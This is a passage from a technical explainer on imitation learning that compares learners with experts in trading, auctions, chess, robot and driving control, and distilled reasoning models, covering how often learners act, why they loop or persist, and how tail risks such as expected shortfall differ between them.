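In the portfolio comparison, simulated returns were off by 1.8 percentage points for one investor and 19.4 for another, although their activity scores were similar, at 0.65 and 0.63. These scores are macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed trades and false alarms.

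The models did not predict trade sizes, so He and colleagues used the median purchase size and median fraction of a holding sold from each investor's real trades. These medians covered the whole period, including days after the prediction. The simulation made sales before purchases, and when no typical size was available, it skipped purchases and sold entire holdings. Some of the 19.4 points may therefore come from the sizing rules. The comparison also left out trading costs, deposits, withdrawals and price movements within the day.

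### Less variety than people

A learner can also act too often or too rarely because its choices are too similar. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared language models with people who had each sold an item in 60 auctions. In each auction, the seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, and the item doesn't sell if every bid is below it. Otherwise, the highest bidder pays the greater of the second-highest bid and the reserve. The researchers simulated 40 sellers with each of three models, using the age, gender and field of study of real participants.

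The models earned slightly more than people on average, at 33.0 to 34.5 per round compared with 32.8. But their reserve prices varied less, with a standard deviation of 8 to 12 compared with 23 for people. The human prices had an entropy of 5.08 bits, which is as much variety as about 34 equally common prices, while the models' prices had as much variety as three to eight. Some people set reserves at the top of the range, but no model went above 80.

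The researchers then showed each model the first 30 rounds of one person's record and asked it to continue in the same way. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's and the person's prices fell from about 0.62 to 0.31, where 0 means the distributions are identical. Variety roughly doubled but stayed below the upper range for humans.

Feng and colleagues mention low-temperature sampling as one likely cause of such uniformity, but their results barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, which suggests another cause. If a model already puts most of its probability on one or two prices, sampling at temperature 1 still produces little variety. The three models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old and were not trained specifically on auction records, so the size of the gap may differ in current models or purpose-built imitators.

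### Chess, where the change can help

In chess, the rare actions that sharpening removes include blunders. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, nine neural networks that each imitate online players at a different skill level. Each network was trained on 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with the bands running from 1100 to 1999 (higher ratings mean stronger players). Given a position, Maia plays the move it rates most likely for a person at that level. Each network matched the human move a little over half the time at the skill level it predicted best.

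In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that every version of Maia plays above the ratings of the human players it learned to imitate. They likened playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

This effect can be large. Suppose a player chooses a sound move 95% of the time and otherwise makes one of five different blunders, each with probability 1%. The player's chance of completing 40 moves without a blunder is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. A learner that copies these probabilities and samples from them has the same chance. If it samples at a temperature of 0.5 instead, its chance of blundering on a move falls from 5% to 0.055%. It then plays 98% of its games without a blunder, even though the player it copied already chose the sound move 95% of the time.

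*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states the committee idea as a theorem. It assumes that in every situation each expert is equally likely to have supplied the recorded decision. A learner that fits the records perfectly and samples decisions in the proportions recorded earns the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward. At a low enough sampling temperature, the learner in effect follows a majority vote among the experts, and it beats the best expert exactly when always taking the most popular choice would.

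To test this, they trained networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and matched each network against the chess program Stockfish. With the temperature near zero, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third network's rating did not exceed the highest in its training data. The researchers suggest that weaker players make more varied mistakes, so a vote removes more of them. In common positions, moves were indeed most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500. The comparison excludes most middlegame positions because hardly any occur twice.

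In games played by the 1000-capped network, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in a few positions. Part of the networks' higher rating may have come from making fewer illegal moves at the lower temperature, since five failed attempts in a row counted as a lost game.

A majority vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters make. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, and adds that an imitator can also outperform its experts by drawing on each one's specialty or by combining knowledge that no single expert had put together. Chess players share many mistakes. CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, reported that even when a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Anderson and colleagues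 show a position in which the Maia models for players rated below about 1500 choose a tempting but wrong pawn move. If 60% of such players choose that move, the corresponding Maia plays it every time.

A learner can also reproduce an action that is rare overall if the situation makes it likely. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess program that treats resigning as one more possible move. Allie resigned only if resignation was more likely than every legal move and the game looked nearly lost, yet it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people did and in 0.1% of those where they played on. Few moves are resignations, but resigning can be the most likely choice in a hopeless position. Over 40 positions, though, a 0.1% chance of resigning at each could end as many as 4% of games too early.

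### Sampling the moves instead

The missing blunders are a fault in a sparring partner meant to play at a chosen level. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had Allie play thousands of online games against people. When it sampled its moves at a temperature of 1 and was set to its opponent's rating, it performed at a rating of 1134 against players rated about 1100. A version that always played the most likely move performed at 1799, but it was also set to imitate a 2500-rated player, so the comparison overstates the effect of sharpening.

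Against opponents rated about 2500, the sampling version performed at only 2136. Adding a search through possible continuations, which ran longer in positions where the program expected a person to think longer, raised performance to 2528, even though the share of recorded human moves that the program matched hardly changed, going from 55.7% to 55.9%. Under the usual rating formula, a player 392 points stronger should score about 90% against the weaker one. The likely reason for the difference in strength is that strong players calculate ahead, which a single pass through the network reproduces poorly, and no method of sampling from its probabilities can make up for that.

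Researchers disagree on whether imitation itself makes blunders too rare. Log loss is lowest when the learner gives each move its true probability, however small, so a blunder that players make 5% of the time should get a probability of 5%. The blunder disappears when someone takes only the learner's most likely move. *Otter* (2026), however, reports that its model, which takes the players' clocks and earlier moves into account, systematically underpredicts blunders. The paper calls this intrinsic to supervised learning on human games, because rare events carry little weight in the training loss.

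*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) supports this second view. In 183,426 positions where people were in time trouble, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. A model that was given the clock reading blundered on 11.4%, and a model without it blundered on 9.5%. When the first model was given a false reading with plenty of time left, its rate dropped to 9.0%. Imitation can evidently reproduce the frequency of rare mistakes if the learner has information about what makes them more or less likely. The model without the clock played too weakly when time was ample and too well when it was short, as one would expect from a single policy averaged over both conditions.

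The usual accuracy tests would miss this because they leave out moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of matched moves to 57.1% with its model Maia-3, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia models on the same positions. Its test set excludes those low-time moves, as do the ones for Maia and Allie.

A model can match fewer of an expert's moves while coming closer to the expert's overall mix of moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted a later Maia model to each of 16 champions. Adding search reduced its match with the champions' moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but also brought its distribution of moves closer to theirs. The divergence fell from 0.141 to 0.101, where 0 means identical and two samples of one champion's games differ by 0.046 on average.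 The researchers warn that some of this gain may occur because search and their data compression smooth the distributions. Their measure also sorts moves into a 15 by 15 grid, where quite different moves can share a cell.

Playing strength is an unreliable guide to what a sampling learner has learned. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) found that when chess policies sample their moves, their measured strength largely reflects how concentrated their probabilities are. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which imitates any skill level on request, in positions where it blunders at a low setting and finds the best move at a high one. Its internal state encoded features such as threats to pieces about equally well at every setting. Retraining only the final layer raised its rate of best moves at the lowest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. The model already had the knowledge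 needed for better moves, but it had to be retrained on the right answers to use it, because lowering the temperature was not enough.

### What calibration repairs

A learner is calibrated if the expert takes an action 20% of the time when the learner gives it a 20% probability, and the same holds for every other probability. If a calibrated learner samples its actions from these probabilities, its average frequency for each action over the expert's situations equals the expert's. A common way to calibrate a learner is to choose the single temperature that gives the lowest log loss on recordings held out of training. This undoes sharpening or flattening that affects every state to the same degree. In chess, it also restores the expert's blunders, so it suits a sparring partner better than a program meant to win.

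A single temperature can't repair an error confined to some states. The flawed learner in the in-or-out example has only one error: it leaves with probability 0.09 instead of 0.18. A temperature of 1.53 corrects this but also raises the chance of entering to 0.072, so the share of days in the position rises from 18.2% to 28.7%, further from the expert's 10%. Correcting the two probabilities separately would work, but someone first has to notice that days in and days out need separate treatment.

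Calibration also doesn't supply missing information. A simulated investor that trades with probability 24.8% every day is perfectly calibrated on the records of He and colleagues and trades at the right rate, but it would trade on only 24.8% of the days when the real investors did, less than half as many as Luna identified. The chess model without a clock has the same problem, and if its games involved more time trouble than the recorded ones, its overall blunder rate would also be wrong.

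A learner can also be calibrated for one quantity and far off on another. Suppose the expert holds the position on 10% of days, and the learner holds it each day with probability 10%, regardless of the day before. The learner is calibrated for how often it holds the position, but it enters an average of 22.5 times in 250 days, five times as often as the expert, and pays trading costs each time.

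## Why does a learner stay with a course of action longer, or drop it sooner?

In the in-or-out example, a learner that holds the position on a random tenth of all days has a mean spell of 1.1 days, compared with 5.6 days for the expert. Other learners hold a position, remain at a standstill or continue a line of reasoning long after the expert would have moved on. Researchers have found three main causes. The learner may copy its own last action, lack memory or information that the expert used, or give too little probability to the one decision that would end the spell.

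### Copying the last action

Lee's drone had learned to repeat its last command. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows how well this habit can score on recordings, with the example of a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes until the light turns green and then presses the throttle. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the moment of the change. In a one-minute recording with ten decisions a second, it agrees with the expert on 599 of 600 decisions, but when it drives by itself, it keeps braking and never moves off.

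Behavior cloning can learn to repeat the last action whenever the inputs reveal it. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the learner mistakes this effect of braking for its cause and brakes only when the light is already on.

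In one test, some learners received the previous action as an extra input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the Atari games, it appeared as a number on the screen. All the learners reached almost zero error on held-out expert decisions, but those that saw the previous action needed many more recordings to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the score.

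They also cite an experiment by other researchers in the video game GTA V, where a driving network that saw the car's past positions predicted driving in held-out data better than one that didn't. When it drove on its own, it covered about half as much distance as the other network (145 compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 compared with 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

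Wen and colleagues measured how much learners copied their own earlier actions in six simulated robot tasks. Each learner saw the current and previous observations. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. For the humanoid robot, this network's mean squared error was 0.69 on the expert's runs but only 0.018 on the learner's. The learner's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and the learners with the largest gap in predictability tended to earn the least reward. Some learners never got a running robot to move, and a walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it.

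Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found the same fault, which they called the inertia problem, in simulated city traffic. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the recordings, a stopped car almost always stays stopped for the next instant, so the network learned to associate low speed with no acceleration. As a result, the car stopped too often and had difficulty restarting. The training loss, average absolute error, probably contributed. The best single guess under that loss is the median action, which at a standstill is no throttle.

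Removing speed from the network's inputs would not be a simple fix, because the network needs it to control acceleration and braking. More demonstrations may not help either. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, and Codevilla and colleagues found that beyond a certain amount, extra demonstrations brought smaller gains and could worsen driving in unfamiliar environments.

*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts an inertia failure when the car has stood still for the last eight seconds before time runs out. Other vehicles can get a stalled car moving again because their movement changes the network's input, so an empty road is the harder test. The paper's network also learned to predict whether the car should move, which greatly reduced inertia failures, though some remained at traffic lights.

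### Mistaking its own guesses for the expert's

A learner can also repeat itself because it misinterprets its own past actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) calls this the latching effect and demonstrates it with a choice among five levers. The same lever is correct throughout a run. The expert knows which one it is, but the learner sees only the earlier pulls and the unreliable feedback after each one.

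Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each wrong one 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is right 90% of the time. The learner starts with no information, pulls lever 1 at random and gets negative feedback. Since the pull was random, only the feedback counts as evidence, and the probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 20% to

0.1 / (0.1 + 4 × 0.9) = 2.7%

But in the recordings the expert made every pull, so a pull was itself strong evidence. A learner trained on them multiplies each lever's probability by the chance that the expert would have made that pull:

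(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.9) = 50%

The negative feedback has therefore left the learner more confident in the wrong lever. If it pulls lever 1 and gets negative feedback again, the probability rises to 80%.

In the settings where cloning failed, the learner was still pulling its first random lever after 2,000 steps, so it was right in only one run in five. Swamy and colleagues found a sharp boundary between these settings and those where the learner recovered. With the expert above, the learner loses confidence in a wrong lever only if the feedback is wrong less than about 3% of the time. A less accurate expert makes latching less likely, because that expert's pulls are weaker evidence of which lever is right.

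In another experiment, simulated robots trained to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. The cloned learners performed worse when they were given the last five steps of history. The added history did not hurt learners that had received the expert's corrections on their own runs.

A related error arises when the recorded actions contain lasting noise that the expert did not intend. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline fares, which depend on the expert's chosen margin and on fluctuating costs that the expert can't see when choosing that margin. Suppose the intended fare is always $100 and nine-tenths of each day's cost disturbance carries over to the next. A learner that saw a fare of $110 yesterday will predict $109 today. If it sets fares by this rule,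 it will prolong its own accidental deviations as well.

### Missing memory and private information

A learner that can't see the past can't copy it, but it may also be unable to keep to a plan. Suppose an expert holds every position for exactly ten days, and the learner sees only whether it is in the position today. At best, the learner can leave with probability 0.1 each day. It then holds positions for ten days on average, like the expert, but leaves 61% of them early and holds others far too long.

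The same thing happens when the expert chooses between two routes at the start of a run and the learner has to infer the choice from the current view. Near the start, both routes look reasonable, so a learner that samples its actions may choose left, then right, then left again. Once it is far enough along one route, it can infer the choice from its position and stops switching.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the expert. They trained diffusion policies that saw only the two latest camera frames and predicted 15 actions at a time. The robot could carry out 1 to 15 of these before looking again. In a simulated furniture-assembly task, one scripted expert based its actions only on what those two frames could show. Another followed a hidden plan, paused for up to 16 steps and repeated its alignment movements a hidden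 number of times.

Policies that imitated a memoryless expert did best, or nearly best, when they took a new observation after every action. Policies that imitated a person or an expert with memory did best when they carried out several actions before observing again. The same contrast between human and memoryless experts appeared in three other simulated tasks. Carrying out several actions in a row between observations substitutes for memory, because the policy has fewer chances to switch to a different course of action.

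The failures included early switching and endless repetition. In a kitchen task, a robot approached a light switch, then suddenly turned toward a knob and hit something. In a pushing task, a robot wavered between two ways of moving a block until time ran out. In the furniture task, robots kept lining up a table leg without ever inserting it. The expert might have made any one of these movements, but a robot that sees only two frames can't tell how many times it has already lined up the leg or how long it has paused.

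Giving the policies more frames helped. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with memory, the best policies received 12 to 20 frames, took in new frames after at most three actions, and succeeded in 93.2% of runs. The best two-frame policy succeeded in 90.6%, but only when it carried out six actions at a time. Expert corrections fixed missed insertions and similar errors but did not eliminate the repeated alignments, because the corrections also depended on memory that the policy lacked.

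Giving the learner more history can't always make up for its not knowing what the expert knew. In the walking-robot experiments, Song and colleagues found that the hidden state was hardest to predict early in a run. A wrong guess at that stage also has the most time to become entrenched, as it does with the levers.

### Too predictable or not predictable enough

Work on robots in 2025 seemed to contradict the copying results. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, trained one network to predict each of the expert's actions from the action before, and another to do the same for the learner's. They then calculated

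predictability ratio = (prediction error on the expert's actions) / (prediction error on the learner's actions)

A ratio above 1 means the learner's actions follow from its previous ones more closely than the expert's do. In three simulated tasks, older regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, even though they saw the last 16 time steps. Training them to also reconstruct their past actions raised the ratio close to the expert's level and improved success rates.

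These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the ratio measures how regular the actions are, not whether the learner copies them. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left in half its runs, steering at about −1, and on the right in the rest, steering at about +1. A regression policy that has no information about which route the expert chose outputs the average, 0, at every step. Its actions are perfectly predictable, although it copies nothing. A diffusion policy without that information picks −1 or +1 at random at each step, so its actions are almost unpredictable. The ratio is therefore above 1 for the regression policy and below 1 for the diffusion policy, although both lack the same information.

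Diffusion policies do not always underuse their history. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and found that a long history causes less trouble than earlier work had suggested, if the network design is suitable and there are enough recordings. The design Torne and colleagues used performed poorly even after adjustment, and reconstructing past actions was not always enough. Part of the improvement came from freezing the image-processing part of the network, which the 2025 paper treated only as a way to save memory.

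Agarwal and colleagues also separated failures of memory from failures of skill. In one task, a robot had to push a block to the center and then return it to where it started. Policies with a short history usually pushed the block back to one of the possible starting places but often chose the wrong one. Policies with a long history usually chose correctly when they managed the pushing. But when trained on few recordings, they often failed at the pushing, so they did worse overall than the short-history policies even though the task requires memory.

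History helps a learner when it reveals something the expert knew, such as where the block started. It does harm when the learner can predict the next action from the last one instead of from the reason for it, as at the traffic light, or when the history contains noise that the expert never intended, as in the airline fares.

### Why reasoning models loop

A learner can also get stuck by making a small error at a turning point, a decision where one choice moves the run forward and another returns it to where it was. The clearest evidence comes from reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Researchers had already described repetition in generated text by 2018, and later work linked it to low sampling temperatures and to repetition in the training text. The problem became less severe as models grew and training data improved, but it returned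 with reasoning models, whose training text contains much restating and backtracking.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a teacher, QwQ-32B, with two smaller students, OpenThinker3-7B and OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from the teacher's written reasoning. This training, called distillation, is behavior cloning with a model as the expert. Each model answered 60 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. A response counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

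At temperature 0, the teacher looped in 4% of responses, the larger student in 10% and the smaller one in 30%. A stricter threshold of 60 repetitions hardly changed these rates. Looping became rarer as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings, but the students' answers were still longer than the teacher's. The smaller student looped in 51% of responses to the hardest problems and in 13% of responses to the easiest.

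A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap points to errors in learning. Size explains only part of the gap, since a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 37% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, which is the same size.

Pipis and colleagues then examined one response in which the smaller student got stuck. They cut the text where the final loop began and had the student and the teacher continue from there. At temperature 0, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did. They also sampled 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens from each model and asked GPT-5 whether each one contained an insight needed for the solution.

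| Temperature | Student continuations with an insight | Teacher continuations with an insight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

If the student had the same 2% chance of an insight in every further 2,000 tokens, it would need about 100,000 tokens on average to find one, while the teacher would need about 3,000. The experiment's limit was about 30,000 tokens. These figures come from a single passage, chosen because the student had failed there, so they probably exaggerate the usual difference between the models. They also measure the chance of progress over a long stretch of text, not the probability of any one next token.

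The researchers' main explanation is that the step forward is often harder to learn than the step back. Suppose the teacher moves forward with probability 0.7 and restarts with probability 0.3. Restarting always looks the same, but the right way forward differs from problem to problem, and the student can't tell which of n options is correct. The student then minimizes log loss by giving 0.3 to restarting and 0.7/n to each option. With two options, each gets 0.35, so a student that always takes the most likely action moves forward, though perhaps the wrong way. With three, each gets 0.23, so the same student restarts every time, even though it gives restarting exactly the same probability as the teacher does.

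A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, got stuck in loops when the right path was hard to learn. It was trained to find its way through a simple branching graph in which one of five branches led to the goal. At temperature 0, it kept returning to the start and reached the goal in only 5.5% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from picking a branch at random. Shortening the branches made the right one easier to learn, and the looping disappeared.

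In another experiment, the teacher picked a branch at random on every visit, so there was no hard choice to learn. The network's probabilities were only slightly uneven, but they usually favored the same branch on the next visit. At temperature 0, the network visited its most frequent branch an average of 11.8 times per trial and reached the goal in 44% of trials, compared with about 99% at the higher temperatures tested. It was not simply repeating its own choices, because the runner-up branch also tended to stay the same between visits, although the network almost never took it.

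The longer a loop runs, the more likely it can become to continue. The researchers made one in a thousand training examples do nothing but loop. A trained network's probability of restarting then rose toward 1 as a loop went on, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. The explanation is the same as with the levers. An ordinary example completes one loop with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it completes five in a row with a probability of only 0.0004. After five loops, the probability of being in one of the rare looping examples has therefore risen from 0.1% to 71%. This inference is correct for the training data, but it fails here because the network generated the loops itself.

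### Telling the causes apart

Any of the three causes can produce the same long spell, but changing the learner's inputs, the expert or the temperature should have different effects depending on the cause.

| Test | Copying the last action | Missing memory or information | Error at a turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the record of past actions but not the present situation | The next action follows the changed record | Little change | Little change early in a loop, more after many repetitions |
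| Provide a longer history | Held-out error falls but runs get worse | Runs improve, given enough recordings | Little change |
| Train on an expert that uses only what the learner can see | The fault remains | The fault disappears | The fault remains if the right step is still hard to learn |
| Raise the sampling temperature | Little change if the learner is confident | More switching | Shorter spells |

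Lee's input swaps were a version of the first test, and they showed that the drone was copying. Zeng and colleagues' robots fit the second column because their behavior depended strongly on whether the expert had used memory. The reasoning models fit the third column early in a loop, but after many repetitions they also behave like copiers, so an evaluator has to test them near the start of the loop.

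The cloned car that won't restart is harder to classify. Its speed input encourages it to copy its previous action, but the program it learned from had traffic information that the car lacks, so the car may be missing the expert's reason for moving off. An evaluator could stop the car at a green light and give the network a false speed reading. If the car then presses the throttle, it was copying. If it doesn't, the evaluator could add the expert's traffic information to the inputs and retrain the network. If the car still waits, it probably assigns too low a probability to moving off, even with the information it needs.

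## Why can the worst outcomes differ when the averages agree?

Holding a position too long usually does a learner no harm, but it leads to large losses in the few runs where the market falls during a long hold. These losses may not show up in an average over all runs, because small gains in other runs offset them. Risk managers therefore measure the worst outcomes separately.

### Value at risk, expected shortfall and drawdown

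Value at risk is the loss that a run has a stated probability of not exceeding. At the 95% level, it is the smallest z for which P(L ≤ z) is at least 0.95, where L is the loss over a run. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst runs. Machine-learning papers usually call it conditional value at risk, or CVaR.

Suppose an expert and a learner each complete 100 runs. Both gain $1,000 per run in 94 of them. In the other six, the expert loses $10,000 each time, while the learner loses $2,000 five times and $50,000 once.

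| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | $340 | $340 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | $10,000 | $11,600 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 2.5% | $10,000 | $21,200 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | $10,000 | $50,000 |

The learner looks five times safer than the expert when measured by value at risk, because that measure ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. Expected shortfall includes those losses, but how clearly they show depends on what fraction of the worst outcomes it averages. Bank regulators use the worst 2.5%. The Bank for International Settlements' *Calculation of expected shortfall* requires banks that use their own risk models to compute the measure daily at the 97.5th percentile, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses such a model.

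Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak to a later low within a run, usually given as a share of the peak. An account that goes from $100 to $104, $102, $107 and $110 has a maximum drawdown of 1.9%. One that goes from $100 to $130, $78, $95 and $110 ends with the same gain, but its maximum drawdown is 40%. The order of gains and losses also affects it. Five daily gains of $1 and five daily losses of $1 produce a fall of only $1 if they alternate, but a fall of $5 if all the gains come first. A learner whose losing days cluster can therefore have deeper drawdowns than its expert, even if both have the same daily gains and losses overall.

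### Rare situations weigh little in training

Wang and Yang define imitation error as an average over the situations the expert met. Each kind of situation therefore contributes its frequency times the learner's divergence from the expert there, regardless of the stakes.

Suppose one day in a thousand brings a warning of a crash. The expert sells on such days with probability 0.9, but the learner with probability 0.1. The divergence on those days is 0.8 × log 9 = 1.76 nats, which adds 0.0018 nats to the average. Suppose the learner also misjudges a routine trade, making it with probability 0.03 on all the other days, while the expert makes it with probability 0.02. That adds 0.0019 nats. If a small network can correct only one of the two errors, it lowers its loss slightly more by correcting the routine one.

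The error on warning days changes only 0.08% of decisions. But suppose both traders already hold the position whenever a warning comes, and a crash follows every warning. The chance of being caught in at least one crash in a 250-day year is then 2.5% for the expert and 20% for the learner. If each crash loses $50,000, the learner's extra crashes cost it an average of $40 a day. If it also saves $40 a day in trading costs, the two have the same average result.

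Unlimited recordings and a flexible enough network would remove both errors, but ten years of daily records would contain only two or three warnings. A careful expert can make rare events even rarer in the data. A driver who keeps a long distance from the car ahead has few near-collisions, and a learner that follows more closely will have them more often than its training data suggests.

*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the imitation loss for this reason. The designer sets limits on where the system may go, and the penalty applies only when the expected shortfall of the violations is above zero. This gives weight to rare dangers, but only those covered by the designer's limits.

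### Equal daily rates, unequal spread

A learner can also match the share of experts who act on each day and still have a different spread of outcomes. Suppose half of a pool of experts hold a position for all 250 days of the year and the other half never hold it. The learner can't see which expert it is copying or whether it already holds the position, so the best it can do is to hold the position each day with probability one half.

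On every day, half of the experts and half of the learner's runs are in the position, and both hold it for 125 days on average. But an expert's total is always 0 or 250, while the learner's is nearly always between 105 and 145. If N is the number of days held, its variance has two parts:

Var(N) = (sum of the variances of single days) + (sum of the covariances between different days)

The daily variances depend only on the daily rates, so they sum to 250 × 0.25 = 62.5 for both the learner and the experts. The learner's days are independent, so the covariances are zero and the standard deviation of its total is √62.5, or about 8. For the experts, any one day determines all the others, so the covariances add 15,562.5 to the variance and the standard deviation is 125.

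Here imitation makes the worst years less costly. If holding the position costs $1 a day, the worst 5% of the experts' years cost $250 each, while the worst 5% of the learner's years cost about $141 on average. Imitation doesn't change the risk from a crash confined to a single day, because an expert picked at random and the learner each have a 50% chance of holding the position that day.

If the learner could see its previous position, it would learn never to change it, because none of the experts do. It would then reproduce the pool of experts exactly if half its runs started in the position. Copying the last action is the right rule here, even though it kept the cloned car at the traffic light.

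In the in-or-out example, the error is in the opposite direction. That learner also held the position more often on average, so to isolate the spread, we can consider one that is half as likely as the expert both to enter and to leave, with daily probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09. It holds the position on 10% of days, as the expert does, but whether it holds the position today is a better predictor of whether it will later. The correlation between days k apart is 0.9ᵏ for this learner and 0.8ᵏ for the expert, so the learner's covariances are larger.

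| | Mean days held in 250 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of experts | 125 | 125 |
| Learner that holds at random | 125 | 7.9 |
| In-or-out expert | 25 | 14.1 |
| Learner half as likely to enter and leave | 25 | 20.3 |

This learner holds the position for more than 20 days in a row about once every three years, compared with once every twelve years for the expert. It agrees with the expert on 98.2% of decisions, while the learner that removed the pool's tail agrees on only half. Matching more of the expert's decisions therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller tail.

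### What GAIL matches, and what RAIL found

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, distinguish two summaries of a policy. Its occupancy measure gives, for every step, the probability of being in each state and taking each action there. Its return distribution gives the probability of each total reward over a run. The occupancy measure is enough to work out the average total:

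average return = Σ (probability of the state and action at that step) × (their reward)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same average return under any reward, which is useful when nobody knows what the expert was trying to maximize. But the occupancy measure doesn't record which decisions belong to the same run. The pool and its learner have the same occupancy measure, with half of the runs in the position each day, but their return distributions are very different.

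Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a learner to match the expert's occupancy measure. A second network, the discriminator, estimates whether each state-action pair came from the expert or the learner. The learner acts in the environment and adjusts its policy by trial and error so that its pairs look more like the expert's, while the discriminator keeps training to distinguish them. Because the learner trains on its own runs, it encounters states that behavior cloning would miss. But the discriminator scores each pair separately, so it cannot distinguish ten poor decisions in one run from one poor decision in each of ten runs.

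In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) compared GAIL learners with their experts on five simulated control tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop. They scored 50 runs of each policy with the expert's training cost function. In the table, lower costs are better, and a negative cost is a reward. Value at risk is at the 90% level, and expected shortfall covers the worst 10% of runs.

| Task | Value at risk: expert | GAIL | RAIL | Expected shortfall: expert | GAIL | RAIL |
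|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 5.88 | 9.55 | 7.28 | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −3,755 | −1,758 | −3,746 | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,432 | −2,688 | −3,150 | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −5,403 | −5,314 | −5,404 | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −9,840 | −2,641 | −9,252 | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had a worse expected shortfall than the expert on four tasks and a better one on Walker. Each figure is an average of only five runs. The table also gives no overall averages, so the worse figures could reflect either a heavier tail or generally poorer performance. Histograms of 250 runs on Hopper and Humanoid give more direct evidence that GAIL had heavier tails.

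The remedy was risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL), which adds the expected shortfall of the learner's cost to GAIL's objective. During training the cost comes from the discriminator, because the learner doesn't know the expert's own cost function. For the worst fraction α of runs, a standard formula turns expected shortfall into something a program can minimize:

expected shortfall = the minimum over ν of [ν + (average of max(L − ν, 0)) / α]

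The best ν is the value at risk, so training adjusts ν together with the policy. For the learner with the $50,000 loss, ν = $2,000 and α = 0.05 give $2,000 + (0.01 × $48,000)/0.05 = $11,600, as in the first table.

RAIL had a lower expected shortfall than GAIL on all five tasks. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, it was also lower than the expert's. Lower risk is desirable in a robot, but a learner that takes less risk than the expert is no longer imitating it. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) explains that this can happen because RAIL compares the tail of the learner's runs with the average of the expert's, so training doesn't account for the expert's attitude to risk.

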